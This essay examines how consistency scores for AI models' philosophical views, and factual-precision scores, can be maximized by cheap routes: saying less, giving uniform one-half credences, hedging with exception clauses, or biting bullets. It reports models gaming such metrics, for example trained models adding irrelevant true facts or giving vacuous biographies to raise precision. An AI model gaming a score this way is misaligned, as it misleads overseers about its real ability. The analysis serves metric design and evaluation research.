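# Hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting as cheap routes to coherent philosophical views

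## Scoring philosophical views by their consistency

A philosophical view is a set of claims about questions such as what makes an action right, what knowledge is, or which beings are conscious. Observation seldom settles whether a given claim is true, so philosophers judge a view partly by how well its claims fit together. AI researchers have recently begun to measure this in language models by asking a model many related questions and recording how often its answers conflict. Some hope to use the results to measure philosophical skill, and perhaps later to train models.

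A consistency score has a weakness that philosophers know from their own debates. A person or a model can remove contradictions from a view by claiming less, by hedging (adding qualifications that shield a claim from counterexamples), or by biting the bullet (keeping a theory and accepting a consequence that seems plainly false or wrong). Any of these can be the right response to a hard problem, but they also remove contradictions when the person or model hasn't thought about the problem.

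Consistency here means the absence of contradiction among a set of claims. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and a set of credences is consistent if it obeys the laws of probability. Coherence also requires the claims to support or explain one another. "Paris is in France" and "seven is a prime number" are consistent, but neither gives any reason to believe the other. A commitment is a claim that a person or system accepts and that others can hold them to. The content of a claim is how much it rules out. "It will rain in Leeds before noon" has more content than "it will rain somewhere this week", and "it will rain or it will not" has none.

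### Questions without an answer key

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if people can make progress on it by debating arguments, even though nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it. Examples include whether humans have free will and whether the best theory of ethics is utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, since researchers can run tests. The difference matters for AI because developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can verify, but a program can't verify answers to ethical questions.

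For some ethical questions, we may lack an answer key because none exists. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how philosophers usually proceed. They propose a general principle, test it on particular cases, and then revise either the principle or their intuition about a case, aiming for a "reflective equilibrium" in which the two fit. Intuitions carry weight but can be overruled, and the simplicity of a principle also counts, so two careful people may reach different conclusions. Carlsmith finds it plausible that some questions, such as whether we may use pigs in medical experiments, have no single correct answer that our existing moral practices determine.

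One response is to ask experts, as Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley did with their *AI philosophy competition*. The competition, with a deadline of October 31, 2026, offers $11,000 in prizes, and its judges include the philosophers Cian Dorr and Daniel Greco. Cooper and colleagues also rely on experts, but have them grade arguments instead of conclusions. They reason that people who will never agree about utilitarianism can often agree about whether an objection to it is good. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down with infinite amounts of welfare is sound in general but almost irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

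Expert grading is slow. In the 2025 dataset, a rating took about 5 to 15 minutes even when the position and the argument against it were short, and one person, Emery Cooper, supplied most of the ratings. A developer who wants to score a model on many thousands of answers needs a faster method.

### Agreement on how answers relate

Oesterheld, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who has published on decision theory, argued on his blog for scoring philosophical views by their consistency. He wants a reliable signal that researchers can produce in large quantities. He considers consistency reliable because people who disagree about the answer to a philosophical question often agree about how that answer must relate to answers to other questions.

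His example comes from Newcomb's problem. A highly accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it foresaw that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence for a good outcome, which is taking only the closed box. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is the right choice. But anyone who grants that the theory implies the choice should be at least as confident in the choice as in the theory, and possibly more, since there may be other reasons to make it. If a model reports 70% confidence in evidential decision theory but 40% confidence that taking only the closed box is right, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing which choice is correct.

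A rule like this, which links the answers to different questions, is a consistency constraint. Many constraints also take little work to produce and check, which is Oesterheld's second requirement. A language model can write a question and several paraphrases of it, and if the answers are probabilities or multiple-choice selections, a program can compare them. This also makes the approach attractive in forecasting. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's probabilities, which can be calculated without knowing how the events turned out.

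Oesterheld is more cautious about the signal's value. Some kinds of consistency are good in themselves, such as giving the same answer whatever the user seems to want to hear. His main uncertainty is whether training a model to be consistent about philosophy would also make it think the issues through more carefully and become better at philosophy in general. His preliminary experiments found only weak correlations between consistency and skill at judging arguments. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives a reason why such training might not improve even a very capable system's philosophy. Careful reflection might only make beliefs more coherent, and someone who reasons coherently from wrong starting points can remain wrong.

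### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Consistency became part of a public benchmark on August 12, 2026, when Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combined three tests into a single score in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The team works at Redwood Research and built the index with the AI company Anthropic. They built it because they expect AI systems to do much of the work of reducing risks from AI, and much of that work consists of arguments that nobody can check by experiment.

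The largest of the three tests, LMCA, makes up 60% of the index. It is an expanded version of the 2025 dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, describes the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings of the arguments and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Another 20% of the index comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory with answers that Oesterheld and Cooper regard as correct. Both tests therefore use anchors, which are judgements or known facts that a model's answers have to fit, whether or not the answers are consistent with each other.

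The remaining 20% comes from ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which has no anchor. Every item asks for numerical probabilities or a ranking of preferences. For example, the testers ask one instance of a model for the probability of A, ask another instance of the same model for the probability of "A and B", and check that the second number is no higher than the first. This rule holds for any A and B, however controversial. Because the questions go to separate instances, the model cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first.

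Language models wrote the nearly 14,000 constraints in ACCoRD, which are of 18 types and have all passed through an automated checking pipeline. Only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved by hand count towards the index.

A score of 0 on the index means random guessing. The practical maximum is about 91, because expert ratings are noisy and Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, so that judge would get 51 points from it and at most 40 from the other two tests. As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Models have little room left to improve on DTBench, where Anthropic's Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly. On ACCoRD, even the best models are still well short of perfect consistency, and the researchers are very uncertain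 about when that will change.

ACCoRD claims only that if a model contradicts itself across a group of related questions, nobody should rely on its reasoning about them without further evidence. This claim is modest and hard to dispute, since contradictory answers cannot all be right. It does not follow that a consistent model reasons well, yet a model that becomes more consistent scores higher on the index whatever the reason for the change.

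### Four ways out of a contradiction

A small example shows how many different reasons there can be. Suppose that someone accepts three claims:

1. We should always do what saves the most lives.
2. Killing one patient and transplanting the organs would save five people, and nothing else would save as many.
3. Killing that patient is wrong.

The first two claims imply that we should kill the patient, and the third implies that we should not. The example stipulates that the operation would work and that no further harm would follow, so we can't reject the second claim on the grounds that transplants fail or that people would stop going to hospital. That leaves the other two claims, and at least four ways to restore consistency.

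The person can withdraw claim 1 without replacing it. The remaining claims do not conflict, but the person no longer has a general view about when to save lives, and so has no answer to questions about other emergencies.

The person can also qualify the principle by saying that, other things being equal, we should do what saves the most lives. In the hospital case other things are not equal, because saving the five requires killing someone, so the principle no longer implies that the surgeon should operate. Unless the person explains which things have to be equal, they can give the same reply to any counterexample.

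The person can also reject claim 3 and hold that the surgeon should kill the patient. This position is not vague, because it keeps a simple principle that determines what to do in every case, but most people find its conclusion monstrous.

The last way out, which takes more work, is to find a principle that separates the hospital from the cases in which saving the most lives does seem right. A first attempt might be that we should save the most lives unless doing so requires killing someone. This protects the patient. But in the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn the trolley, and the new principle forbids it. A second attempt might forbid only using a person's body to save others. The surgeon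 needs the patient's organs, whereas the bystander doesn't need the one person to be on the side track. Thomson then described a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. In 1985 she could see no major moral difference between the two layouts. Anyone who holds the second principle therefore has to revise it again or explain why the loop matters.

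The first three exits are the cheap routes, because each removes the contradiction whether or not any argument supports the change. They are not always mistakes. Some utilitarians reject claim 3 after long argument, and someone who withdraws a principle they cannot defend is being honest.

At most two of the three claims can be true, so the three credences can add up to at most 2. This is because their sum is the expected number of true claims, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. A model that assigns 0.90 to claim 1, 0.99 to claim 2 and 0.95 to claim 3 reaches 2.84, far over the limit. If it bites the bullet and lowers claim 3 to 0.10, the sum falls to 1.99, which satisfies the constraint. If it instead abandons claim 1 and lowers that credence to 0.05, the sum is again 1.99. We would expect the same credences from a model that had replaced claim 1 with a carefully worked-out principle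 about using people as means. These last three models get the same score on this constraint. The only difference is that the one with the new principle has taken on a commitment that testers can check against the trolley and the loop, so it has more opportunities to contradict itself. The constraint does not apply to the hedging model, because its qualified principle is compatible with both of the other claims.

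### Degenerate solutions

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning, this often takes the form of a degenerate solution, which maximizes a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

Oesterheld found a loophole while designing his own consistency measure. He had models rate philosophical arguments and slightly reworded copies of them, and measured inconsistency as the squared difference between the average ratings of each argument and its copy. A model that gives nearly every argument the same rating does very well on this measure, although its ratings are useless. He therefore divided the result by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset, so that a model must also distinguish between arguments to score well. He points out that this correction has a loophole too. A model can raise its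 variance by giving many ratings of exactly 0 and 1, which may even make it easier to rate the reworded copies identically.

It is unclear whether ACCoRD includes any such correction. Cooper and colleagues do not say in their announcement how they compute the score or whether uninformative answers lose points, and they refer readers to the index's website for further details. The one constraint they give as an example would not penalize hedging by itself, because a model that answers 50% to both questions satisfies it. Refusals may also go unpenalized. GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI, declined to fully answer 18% of the items, and the researchers mark its score as resting on incomplete data. This suggests that they leave refused items out of the calculation, in which case a model would lose no points on those items. The weighting limits how much a model can gain in these ways, since consistency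 contributes at most 20 of the index's 100 points. In addition, a model that gave every argument in LMCA the same rating would show no correlation with the experts.

A consistency score matters more in training than in testing, because training pushes a model toward whatever raises the score. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency. They define a function φ that equals 0 when a model's answers to related questions stand in the required relation and −1 when they do not, and propose maximizing its average. For example, if one user asks whether the food additive MSG is safe and another asks whether it is harmful, the two answers should agree. They expect this kind of training to help with several familiar faults, including the tendency to tell users what they want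 to hear.

They also warn that a model could satisfy φ with unhelpful or undesirable behavior, such as by becoming so conservative that it trivially avoids contradiction. How easily a model can do this depends on which constraints the score includes. If paraphrases of a question must receive equivalent answers, a model that replies "it depends" to everything gets the maximum score. But if the model must label each of two contradictory statements true or false, and the labels have to differ, then giving the same label every time fails.

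Pres and colleagues anticipate this objection and suggest two remedies. Developers could train for consistency together with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or they could add consistency training at the end while penalizing the model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. The first remedy depends on how much weight developers give consistency, because a large enough weight favors evasive answers even when they lose points for helpfulness. A reward for specific answers should work against silence and hedging, but it does much less against bullet-biting. A model that declares without qualification that the surgeon should kill the patient has given a specific answer without contradicting itself. Training would discourage that answer only if raters disliked the conclusion, or if the model used to say that the killing was wrong and was penalized for drifting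 from that view.

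## Committing to less

Withdrawing a claim can never make a consistent view inconsistent. If a set of claims could all be true together, so could any smaller selection from them. This includes the empty set, so even someone with no views at all is consistent. But biting the bullet can make a view inconsistent. Someone who decides that the surgeon should kill the patient has added a claim, which may conflict with their other beliefs about killing.

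People who claim more have more chances to contradict themselves. Suppose any two claims in a view have a 1% chance of conflicting, independently of every other pair. Ten claims form 45 pairs, so the chance that none conflict is 0.99 to the power of 45, or about 64%. Fifty claims form 1,225 pairs, and the chance falls to about 0.0005%. Someone who makes fifty claims will therefore almost certainly contradict themselves, even if they are as careful about each pair as someone who makes ten.

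Real conflicts are not independent. Someone who derives fifty judgements from one principle will probably contradict themselves less often than someone who picked them up one at a time. The calculation also ignores sets like the three claims about the surgeon, where any two are consistent but all three together are not. Still, more claims create more chances for contradiction, so a scorer who counts contradictions without adjusting for the number of claims will favor people who say little.

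An obvious correction is to divide the number of conflicts by the number of pairs, which on average gives both people the same score, 1%. But people can still improve their scores by dropping claims that conflict with others. The view with fifty claims has about 12 conflicting pairs on average, so its owner can remove every conflict by giving up at most 12 or so claims, and keep about 38. They don't have to work out which claim in each pair was mistaken, because dropping either one removes the conflict.

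### Credences of one half

A tester can require an answer to every question, but if the answers are credences, a model can still avoid taking sides by answering 0.5 to every yes/no question. This satisfies many of the usual constraints, including the rule about "A and B", the requirement that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, and the limit on the three claims about the surgeon, whose credences add up to 1.5.

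The strategy fails when a tester asks separately about three options of which exactly one must be true: no animals other than humans are conscious, some but not all are, or all are. A model that assigns 0.5 to each has credences that add up to 1.5 instead of 1. A bettor could exploit this by selling the model a bet on each option for 50 cents, with a payout of $1 if that option is true. The model pays $1.50 and gets back $1, whichever option is true.

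A more careful model could assign equal probability to every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be that the questions distinguish, and so give each of the three options a third. Two unrelated claims, A and B, produce four worlds, since each claim can be true or false, and each world gets a quarter. The model then assigns 1/2 to A, 1/4 to "A and B", and 3/4 to "A or B". These answers obey every law of probability, so they cannot violate any consistency constraint.

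Answering this way takes some skill, because the model has to recognize how the questions are related. It also has to use the same list of worlds throughout, since splitting "some but not all" into several narrower options would lower the share that each of the others receives. But it doesn't need any knowledge of animals or consciousness, and being consistent doesn't give it any.

### A reference model that ignores its input

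In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) shows how much a model can gain by spreading its probabilities evenly across the possible answers. The benchmark tests small models that read a short text and return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. A model might judge whether a customer is asking for a refund, which team should handle the request, or how urgent an incident is on a four-level scale. The 240 cases are artificial and come from twelve areas, such as finance, recruiting and legal contracts.

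Feng tests 50 relations, each of which states one law of probability or choice. For example, if the tester merges two teams into one option, that option should receive the sum of their probabilities. A model passes a test if its answers deviate from the law by at most 0.05. The relations fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group scores. The groups cover rewording and relabeling, the influence of other questions in the same batch, the addition of probabilities, logical order (such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A), and changes to the list of options.

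The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Feng also ran a reference model that ignores the text and gives every available answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than any of the 21, although its accuracy was 39.8%, no better than guessing. The tested models' accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 89.2%.

The reference model scored 100 in four of the five groups. It ignores the text of the questions and options, so rewording or reordering them doesn't change its answers. In the fifth group, on adding probabilities, it failed nine of 17 relations and scored 47.1. It gives each of four options 1/4, so if two are merged, the combined option should get 1/2. But there are then three options, and the model gives each 1/3. It also makes the mistake from the animal example, answering 1/2 to a yes-or-no question about whether a particular one of the four options is right, when its earlier answer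 requires 1/4.

The benchmark rewards even probabilities, and ignorance alone does not earn a high score. Another reference model, which answers each new question with random probabilities, was about as inaccurate but scored only 34.5.

The real models often lost points through plain mistakes. Feng asked them yes/no questions, and also asked whether it was false that the answer was yes. The two probabilities of "yes" added up to about 1, as they should, in only 7% of tests on average. In 87% of the failures, both were above one half or both were below it, so the model had in effect answered yes to both questions or no to both. The reference model avoids this contradiction only because its probability is always one half.

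Low confidence can also make a constraint impossible to break. The limit on the three surgeon claims is a special case of a general rule that Feng tests. The probability that several claims are all true must be at least the sum of their probabilities, minus the number of claims, plus 1. In 84% of the tests of this rule, the models' credences were so low that this minimum was zero or negative, so any answer would have passed. Feng concedes that high scores on these tests therefore mean little.

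A developer can move any of these models toward the reference score by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how even its probabilities are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The most probable answer stays the most probable, so accuracy does not change. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "the customer wants a refund" and also 0.9 to "it is false that the customer wants a refund". The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.8. At a temperature of 25, both fall to about 0.52 and add up to 1.04, so the model passes the test even though it still gives each claim a probability above one half.

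Raising the temperature can also be legitimate when it corrects an overconfident model. To distinguish this from excessive flattening, Feng reports the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answers, so lower is better. A higher temperature lowers the score while it corrects overconfidence, but raises it again if it flattens the probabilities further. The score can only be computed when the correct answers are known. The reference model scored 0.602, worse than all the tested models, which ranged from 0.145 to 0.541.

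JevBench guards against skipped tests without needing an answer key. Feng scores a relation only if a model has answered at least 95% of the planned tests, because otherwise a model could look better than it is by skipping the tests it would fail. One model's server rejected requests with many questions, and that model received no overall score. A similar rule would settle how a philosophical benchmark such as ACCoRD should treat refusals, but it would not address credences of one half.

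These were specialized models answering business questions, so we can't infer from the results how often a general-purpose model gives even credences to avoid inconsistency. Among the 21 models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64. A consistency score is therefore some evidence of accuracy when nobody has tuned the models to the test. It becomes less reliable once a developer starts to maximize it, as the reference model illustrates.

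### Short answers and trivial truths

Researchers trying to stop language models from making things up have run into a similar problem. A common method splits a text into single claims, checks each one against Wikipedia or a web search, and reports factual precision, the share of claims that the sources support. This measure ignores everything the text leaves out, so a writer can raise it by stating only the obvious.

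Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to raise their factual precision by committing to less. Ordinary biographies by Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a factual precision of 54.0%. After training on uninformative biographies, which say little more than that a footballer plays football, the model reached 83.0%. A version trained to repeat easy facts in different words reached 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% with uninformative text, far above Mistral's ordinary biographies.

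Their remedy is a filter that decides which claims count. It starts from platitudes that hold for nearly anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists or is famous. It then estimates how probable each claim is, given the platitudes, and weights the claim by the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. The filter discards claims that follow from the platitudes, then picks from the rest the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. With the filter, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the uninformative ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's score fell to 0.68%.

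Training on precision can also make answers shorter. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that a model can state one correct fact much more easily than fifty, although both answers have perfect precision. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had a precision of 45.0% and contained 23.5 supported claims on average. When they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers to each question, precision rose to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell to 17.5.

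The outcome was different when they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. Rewarding precision alone raised precision to 69.7% and the number of supported claims to 30.0. This may be partly because the reward divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a single supported claim earns 0.5 and 49 supported claims earn 0.98. The researchers added the one to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers.

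Instead, the model learned another shortcut, which was to add correct facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such facts are apparently why another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Llama in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a bonus for the number of supported claims raised precision to 74.5% and supported claims to 38.3, but the judge then preferred the answers only 36.9% of the time. A bonus for answers that a judge considered better than the original model's worked. The judge preferred the new answers in 54.4% of comparisons, with precision at 68.1% and 29.0 supported claims.

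A more direct way to penalize omissions is to score recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. This requires a list of those facts. One method estimates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by the typical number for that set of questions. Chen and colleagues reject this estimate because it can exceed 100%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training, so a scorer can count the facts an answer omits.

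A scorer can list the arguments in a philosophical text, even though philosophy has no checklist of true answers. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories and had models recover either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. The answers can be marked without deciding whether the arguments are sound. They scored precision and recall and combined them into an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low. A model that names one of four premises and adds nothing has perfect precision but a recall of 25%, so its F1 is only 0.4.

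In one experiment, the balance between precision and recall depended mostly on how many claims a model made, and models tended to make too many. Asked for a conclusion, they often listed three to six candidates even though only one was correct. Telling Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises the argument contained raised its F1 score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. The scores are rough, because the language model that marked the answers agreed only moderately with a human. Still, the experiment shows that recall can be measured for philosophical material if the task is to report what a text argues. To measure it when the task is to say what is true, someone would have to list the questions that every serious view must answer.

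A consistency score is easier to exploit than factual precision, because a claim must be true to count toward precision, while consistency only requires that it not contradict the model's other claims.

### What silence costs

Philosophers have proposed several ways to penalise saying too little. Many of them start from William James, who held in 1896 that we have two separate aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. A person who cares only about avoiding errors should believe nothing. James replied that leaving a question open is also a decision, and that it comes "with the same risk of losing the truth" (quoted in *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, 2015).

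Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, quantifies this by scoring beliefs. A true belief earns R, a false belief loses W, and a claim you don't believe scores zero. If your credence in a claim is c, believing it has an expected gain of c × R and an expected loss of (1 − c) × W. Believing it is better than not believing it when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when c is greater than W/(R + W).

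If R is 1 and W is 3, the threshold is 0.75. At a credence of 0.6, believing the claim has an expected value of 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6, and believing its negation has an expected value of 0.4 − 1.8, or −1.4. Silence is best because its value is 0. If the penalty for an error, W, is only 1, the threshold drops to 0.5 and believing the claim has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, so the same person with the same evidence should commit.

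A scorer who only looks for contradictions penalizes sets of beliefs in which at least one must be false, but gives no credit for true beliefs. This in effect sets R to 0. The threshold is then 1, and the rule recommends believing only what is certain.

When R is greater than 0, complete silence can be a mistake whatever the evidence is. Suppose that exactly one of ten theories is correct and you have no idea which. Saying nothing about any of them scores 0. If you deny each of them, nine denials are true and one is false, so with R at 1 and W at 3 you score 9 − 3 = 6, no matter which theory is correct. In general, with n possibilities, denying each one beats silence unless the penalty for a false belief is at least n − 1 times the reward for a true one. This threshold rises with the number of possibilities someone can distinguish, which makes silence harder to defend.

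The ten denials contradict the belief that one of the theories is correct, so the silent person would score higher on consistency. Easwaran accepts that a reasonable person may have inconsistent beliefs. His main example is an author who believes every claim in her book but also believes that it contains an error, because every earlier book on the subject did. If the book makes 50 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 8%. With the same R and W, her expected score for believing them all is still 40, compared with 0 if she withdrew them.

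In the basic version of this theory, every true belief earns the same reward, whether it is a platitude or a discovery. The theory therefore penalizes having no opinion, but not having only trivial ones. To penalize triviality as well, a theory has to take account of content. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a theory has more content the more it forbids, and that high content therefore goes with low probability. The filter for biographies relies on the same connection when it gives improbable claims more weight. But content cannot be the only aim, because a contradiction forbids everything and would therefore count as the best theory.

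Isaac Levi's book *Gambling with Truth* (1967) combined truth and content in a formula for the expected value of an answer. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, reduce the formula to the answer's probability minus q × k/n, where n is the number of possible answers to the question, k is how many of them the given answer leaves open, and q, between 0 and 1, represents boldness. At q = 0 only probability matters, so the safest answer is the best one. This leads to what *Guessing as Compression* calls "maximally vacuous guesses", such as the guess that some country will win the World Cup.

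Dorst and Mandelkern's formula instead multiplies an answer's probability by J^Q, where Q is the share of possible answers that the answer rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values information. In their example, a student has offers from four law schools, and past applicants in that position chose Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. The table applies both formulas to four guesses about where the student will go.

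| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Levi, q = 1 | Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.52 |
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.27 |

With these settings, both formulas favor "Yale or Harvard". In Dorst and Mandelkern's version, the empty answer wins if J is below 1.67, and "Yale" wins if J is above 10.25. Because they count only the answers to the question at hand, "Yale, and it's cold in London" gets no extra credit for mentioning the weather. The bonus for detail in the Leon Wildes case lacked this protection against irrelevant additions.

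Neither formula specifies how much to value information. Dorst and Mandelkern allow any value of J from 1 upward, so a person who places no value on information may reasonably give the empty answer. That freedom is sensible in a theory of what people may guess, but a developer using the formula in training would have to choose a number, which would determine how often the model commits itself. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, analyze the same trade-off without assigning values to true and false guesses, so the basic idea does not depend on either formula.

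Rewarding informative guesses can create inconsistency. "Yale" is a good guess about which school the student will choose. But "no" is the better guess about whether the student will choose Yale, because the probability is only 38%. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that guessing what is most likely really does conflict with giving guesses that fit together. A consistency check comparing the two answers would report a contradiction, which a model could avoid by answering the open question with "one of the four". Asking for credences instead of guesses removes the problem, because the right answer to both questions is then 38%.

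### When silence is right

On Easwaran's account, silence about a claim is right when neither the claim nor its negation passes the threshold for belief. He assumes that a false belief is at least as bad as a true belief is good, so a credence of exactly 0.5 never passes. Someone who has considered the arguments about free will and finds them evenly balanced should not pick a side to seem decisive. Silence also makes sense if a question has no correct answer, as Carlsmith suspects of some ethical questions. But anyone who is silent for this reason is committed to the claim that there is no correct answer, which others can challenge.

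A tester can sometimes tell that suspending judgement is a mistake without knowing the truth. Suppose that someone accepts evidential decision theory and grants that it implies taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, yet has no view about which boxes to take. Easwaran shows that this person could do better by accepting the choice and suspending judgement about the theory. If the theory is true, the choice is right as well, and either belief gains R. If the choice is wrong, the theory is false as well, and either belief loses W. If the theory is false but the choice is right, only the belief about the choice gains anything. The swap never does worse and sometimes does better, so the original combination was a mistake. A model could escape this criticism by also withdrawing the theory, so the test works only on models that commit to something.

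If a model stays silent because it is uncertain, its decision to answer should also depend on the stakes. A tester could check this by varying R and W and telling the model their values. A model with a credence of 0.6 should answer when the penalty for an error is 1 and decline when it is 3. If it declines both times, its silence does not follow from the credence it reports. A model that reports 0.5 for everything would also pass this test by declining, since that is correct at both penalties. To show that such a model had grounds for more confidence, a tester needs something to compare its credences with, such as expert ratings of the arguments on each side.

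## Qualifying every claim

A hedged claim still sounds like a thesis, but it rules out less. A reader of "Other things being equal, we should do what saves the most lives" may not notice that this principle no longer settles what the surgeon should do.

Adding "unless E" to a claim P turns it into "P or E", which is true whenever P is. An exception therefore never adds content, and it either raises the claim's probability or leaves it unchanged. If the principle in the surgeon case has an exception that covers the hospital, credences in the three claims no longer have to sum to at most 2, and someone can assign 0.99 to each without breaking any law of probability. If E is "P is false", the result is "P or not P", which rules out nothing.

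### What each hedge still rules out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* distinguishes a comparative use of "other things being equal" (in Latin, *ceteris paribus*) from an exclusive one. The comparative use compares two options that are alike in every other respect. Suppose a rescue boat can reach either an island with five people or an island with one, and the two trips are otherwise alike. The principle that we should save the greater number, other things being equal, then rules out flipping a coin. This is a real commitment, because the philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 for flipping a coin in such cases, to give everyone the same chance.

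In the exclusive use, the principle holds unless something interferes. This is the hedge a speaker can use to answer any counterexample, and unless the speaker explains what counts as interference, it is hard to find anything the principle rules out.

A speaker can also weaken the force of the claim: "There is some reason to do what saves the most lives." This rules out only the view that the number of lives counts for nothing. It is compatible with a duty to operate, with a duty not to, and even with the claim that there is some reason *not* to do what saves the most lives. The speaker can restore some content by explaining how the strength of the reason varies. If it grows with the number of lives, for example, anyone who would permit killing one person to save a thousand must also permit it to save two thousand, and a tester can check whether they do.

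Restricting a principle's scope often preserves more of its content than other ways of qualifying it. "When hospitals hand out scarce drugs, they should do what saves the most lives" rules out giving one patient a supply that could have saved five. It implies nothing about transplants, so the speaker has in effect withdrawn the principle there, but it is as definite as before about scarce drugs. The restriction becomes an easy way to avoid objections when the speaker sets the boundary by whether they like the principle's verdicts. Someone who limits the principle to "ordinary cases", for example, may have no way to recognize an unusual case except that they dislike what the principle implies about it.

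"In some sense, we should do what saves the most lives" is weaker still. It means only that "we should do what saves the most lives" has at least one true reading, as most sentences do. Their negations usually do too, so "in some sense we should" and "in some sense we shouldn't" can both be true, and a contradiction checker would find nothing wrong. Specifying the sense helps only if the resulting claim bears on what to do. "Judged by the number of survivors alone, operating is best" is true, but even someone who thinks the operation is murder can agree with it.

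The last way to qualify a claim, which requires no qualifying words, is to use a sentence that has a bold reading and a trivial one, so that its defenders can switch between them. Shackel (2005), in *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology*, named this a motte and bailey doctrine, after a type of medieval castle. People lived on the pleasant land of the bailey and, when attacked, retreated to the motte, a mound with a tower that was easy to defend but unpleasant to live in.

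Suppose someone claims that saving lives is what matters. They infer that a hospital should close its hospice, which saves nobody, and spend the money on emergency surgery. This inference requires a bold reading of the claim, that nothing else matters. But when asked whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save several others, they reply that they only meant that saving lives is important. The bold reading rules out a great deal, including the claim that killing the patient is wrong, while this trivial one rules out almost nothing. The wording stays the same, so a tester can detect the switch only by working out which reading each argument needs. Several people can also make the switch together, with one asserting the bold reading and another defending the trivial one, so that no individual changes position.

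### The dispute over exception clauses

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether an exception clause leaves a law without content. Earman and Roberts (1999) use the example of the law that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays the same. A government price freeze would be a counterexample, so the law is false without a clause such as "unless something interferes". But the clause may make the law trivial, because there seems to be little hope of listing everything that could interfere.

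In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey defended such laws by arguing that a law with an exception clause has content if every exception has an independent explanation, meaning one that also accounts for something other than the law's failure. *Other Things Being Equal* similarly requires that "real interfering factors" explain the apparent exceptions. Anyone who asserts the law is then committed to a further claim about each exception, which evidence can count against.

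Pietroski and Rey's demand would require the person in the surgeon example to explain why the principle doesn't apply in the hospital, which a bare hedge doesn't do. "Because it would require killing someone" is an independent explanation, since it also explains why we may not murder for an inheritance. But it would also rule out turning the trolley, so anyone who permits that has to find a better explanation.

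The demand may still be too easy to meet. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) consider the supposed law that white substances, other things being equal, are safe for people to consume. Many are, and each exception presumably has a well-supported chemical explanation, so the law meets the demand even though whiteness has nothing to do with safety. Gerhard Schurz proved more generally that if events of some type have deterministic causes that we can identify independently, almost any unrelated type of event can take the place of the cause in a law that satisfies Pietroski and Rey's conditions.

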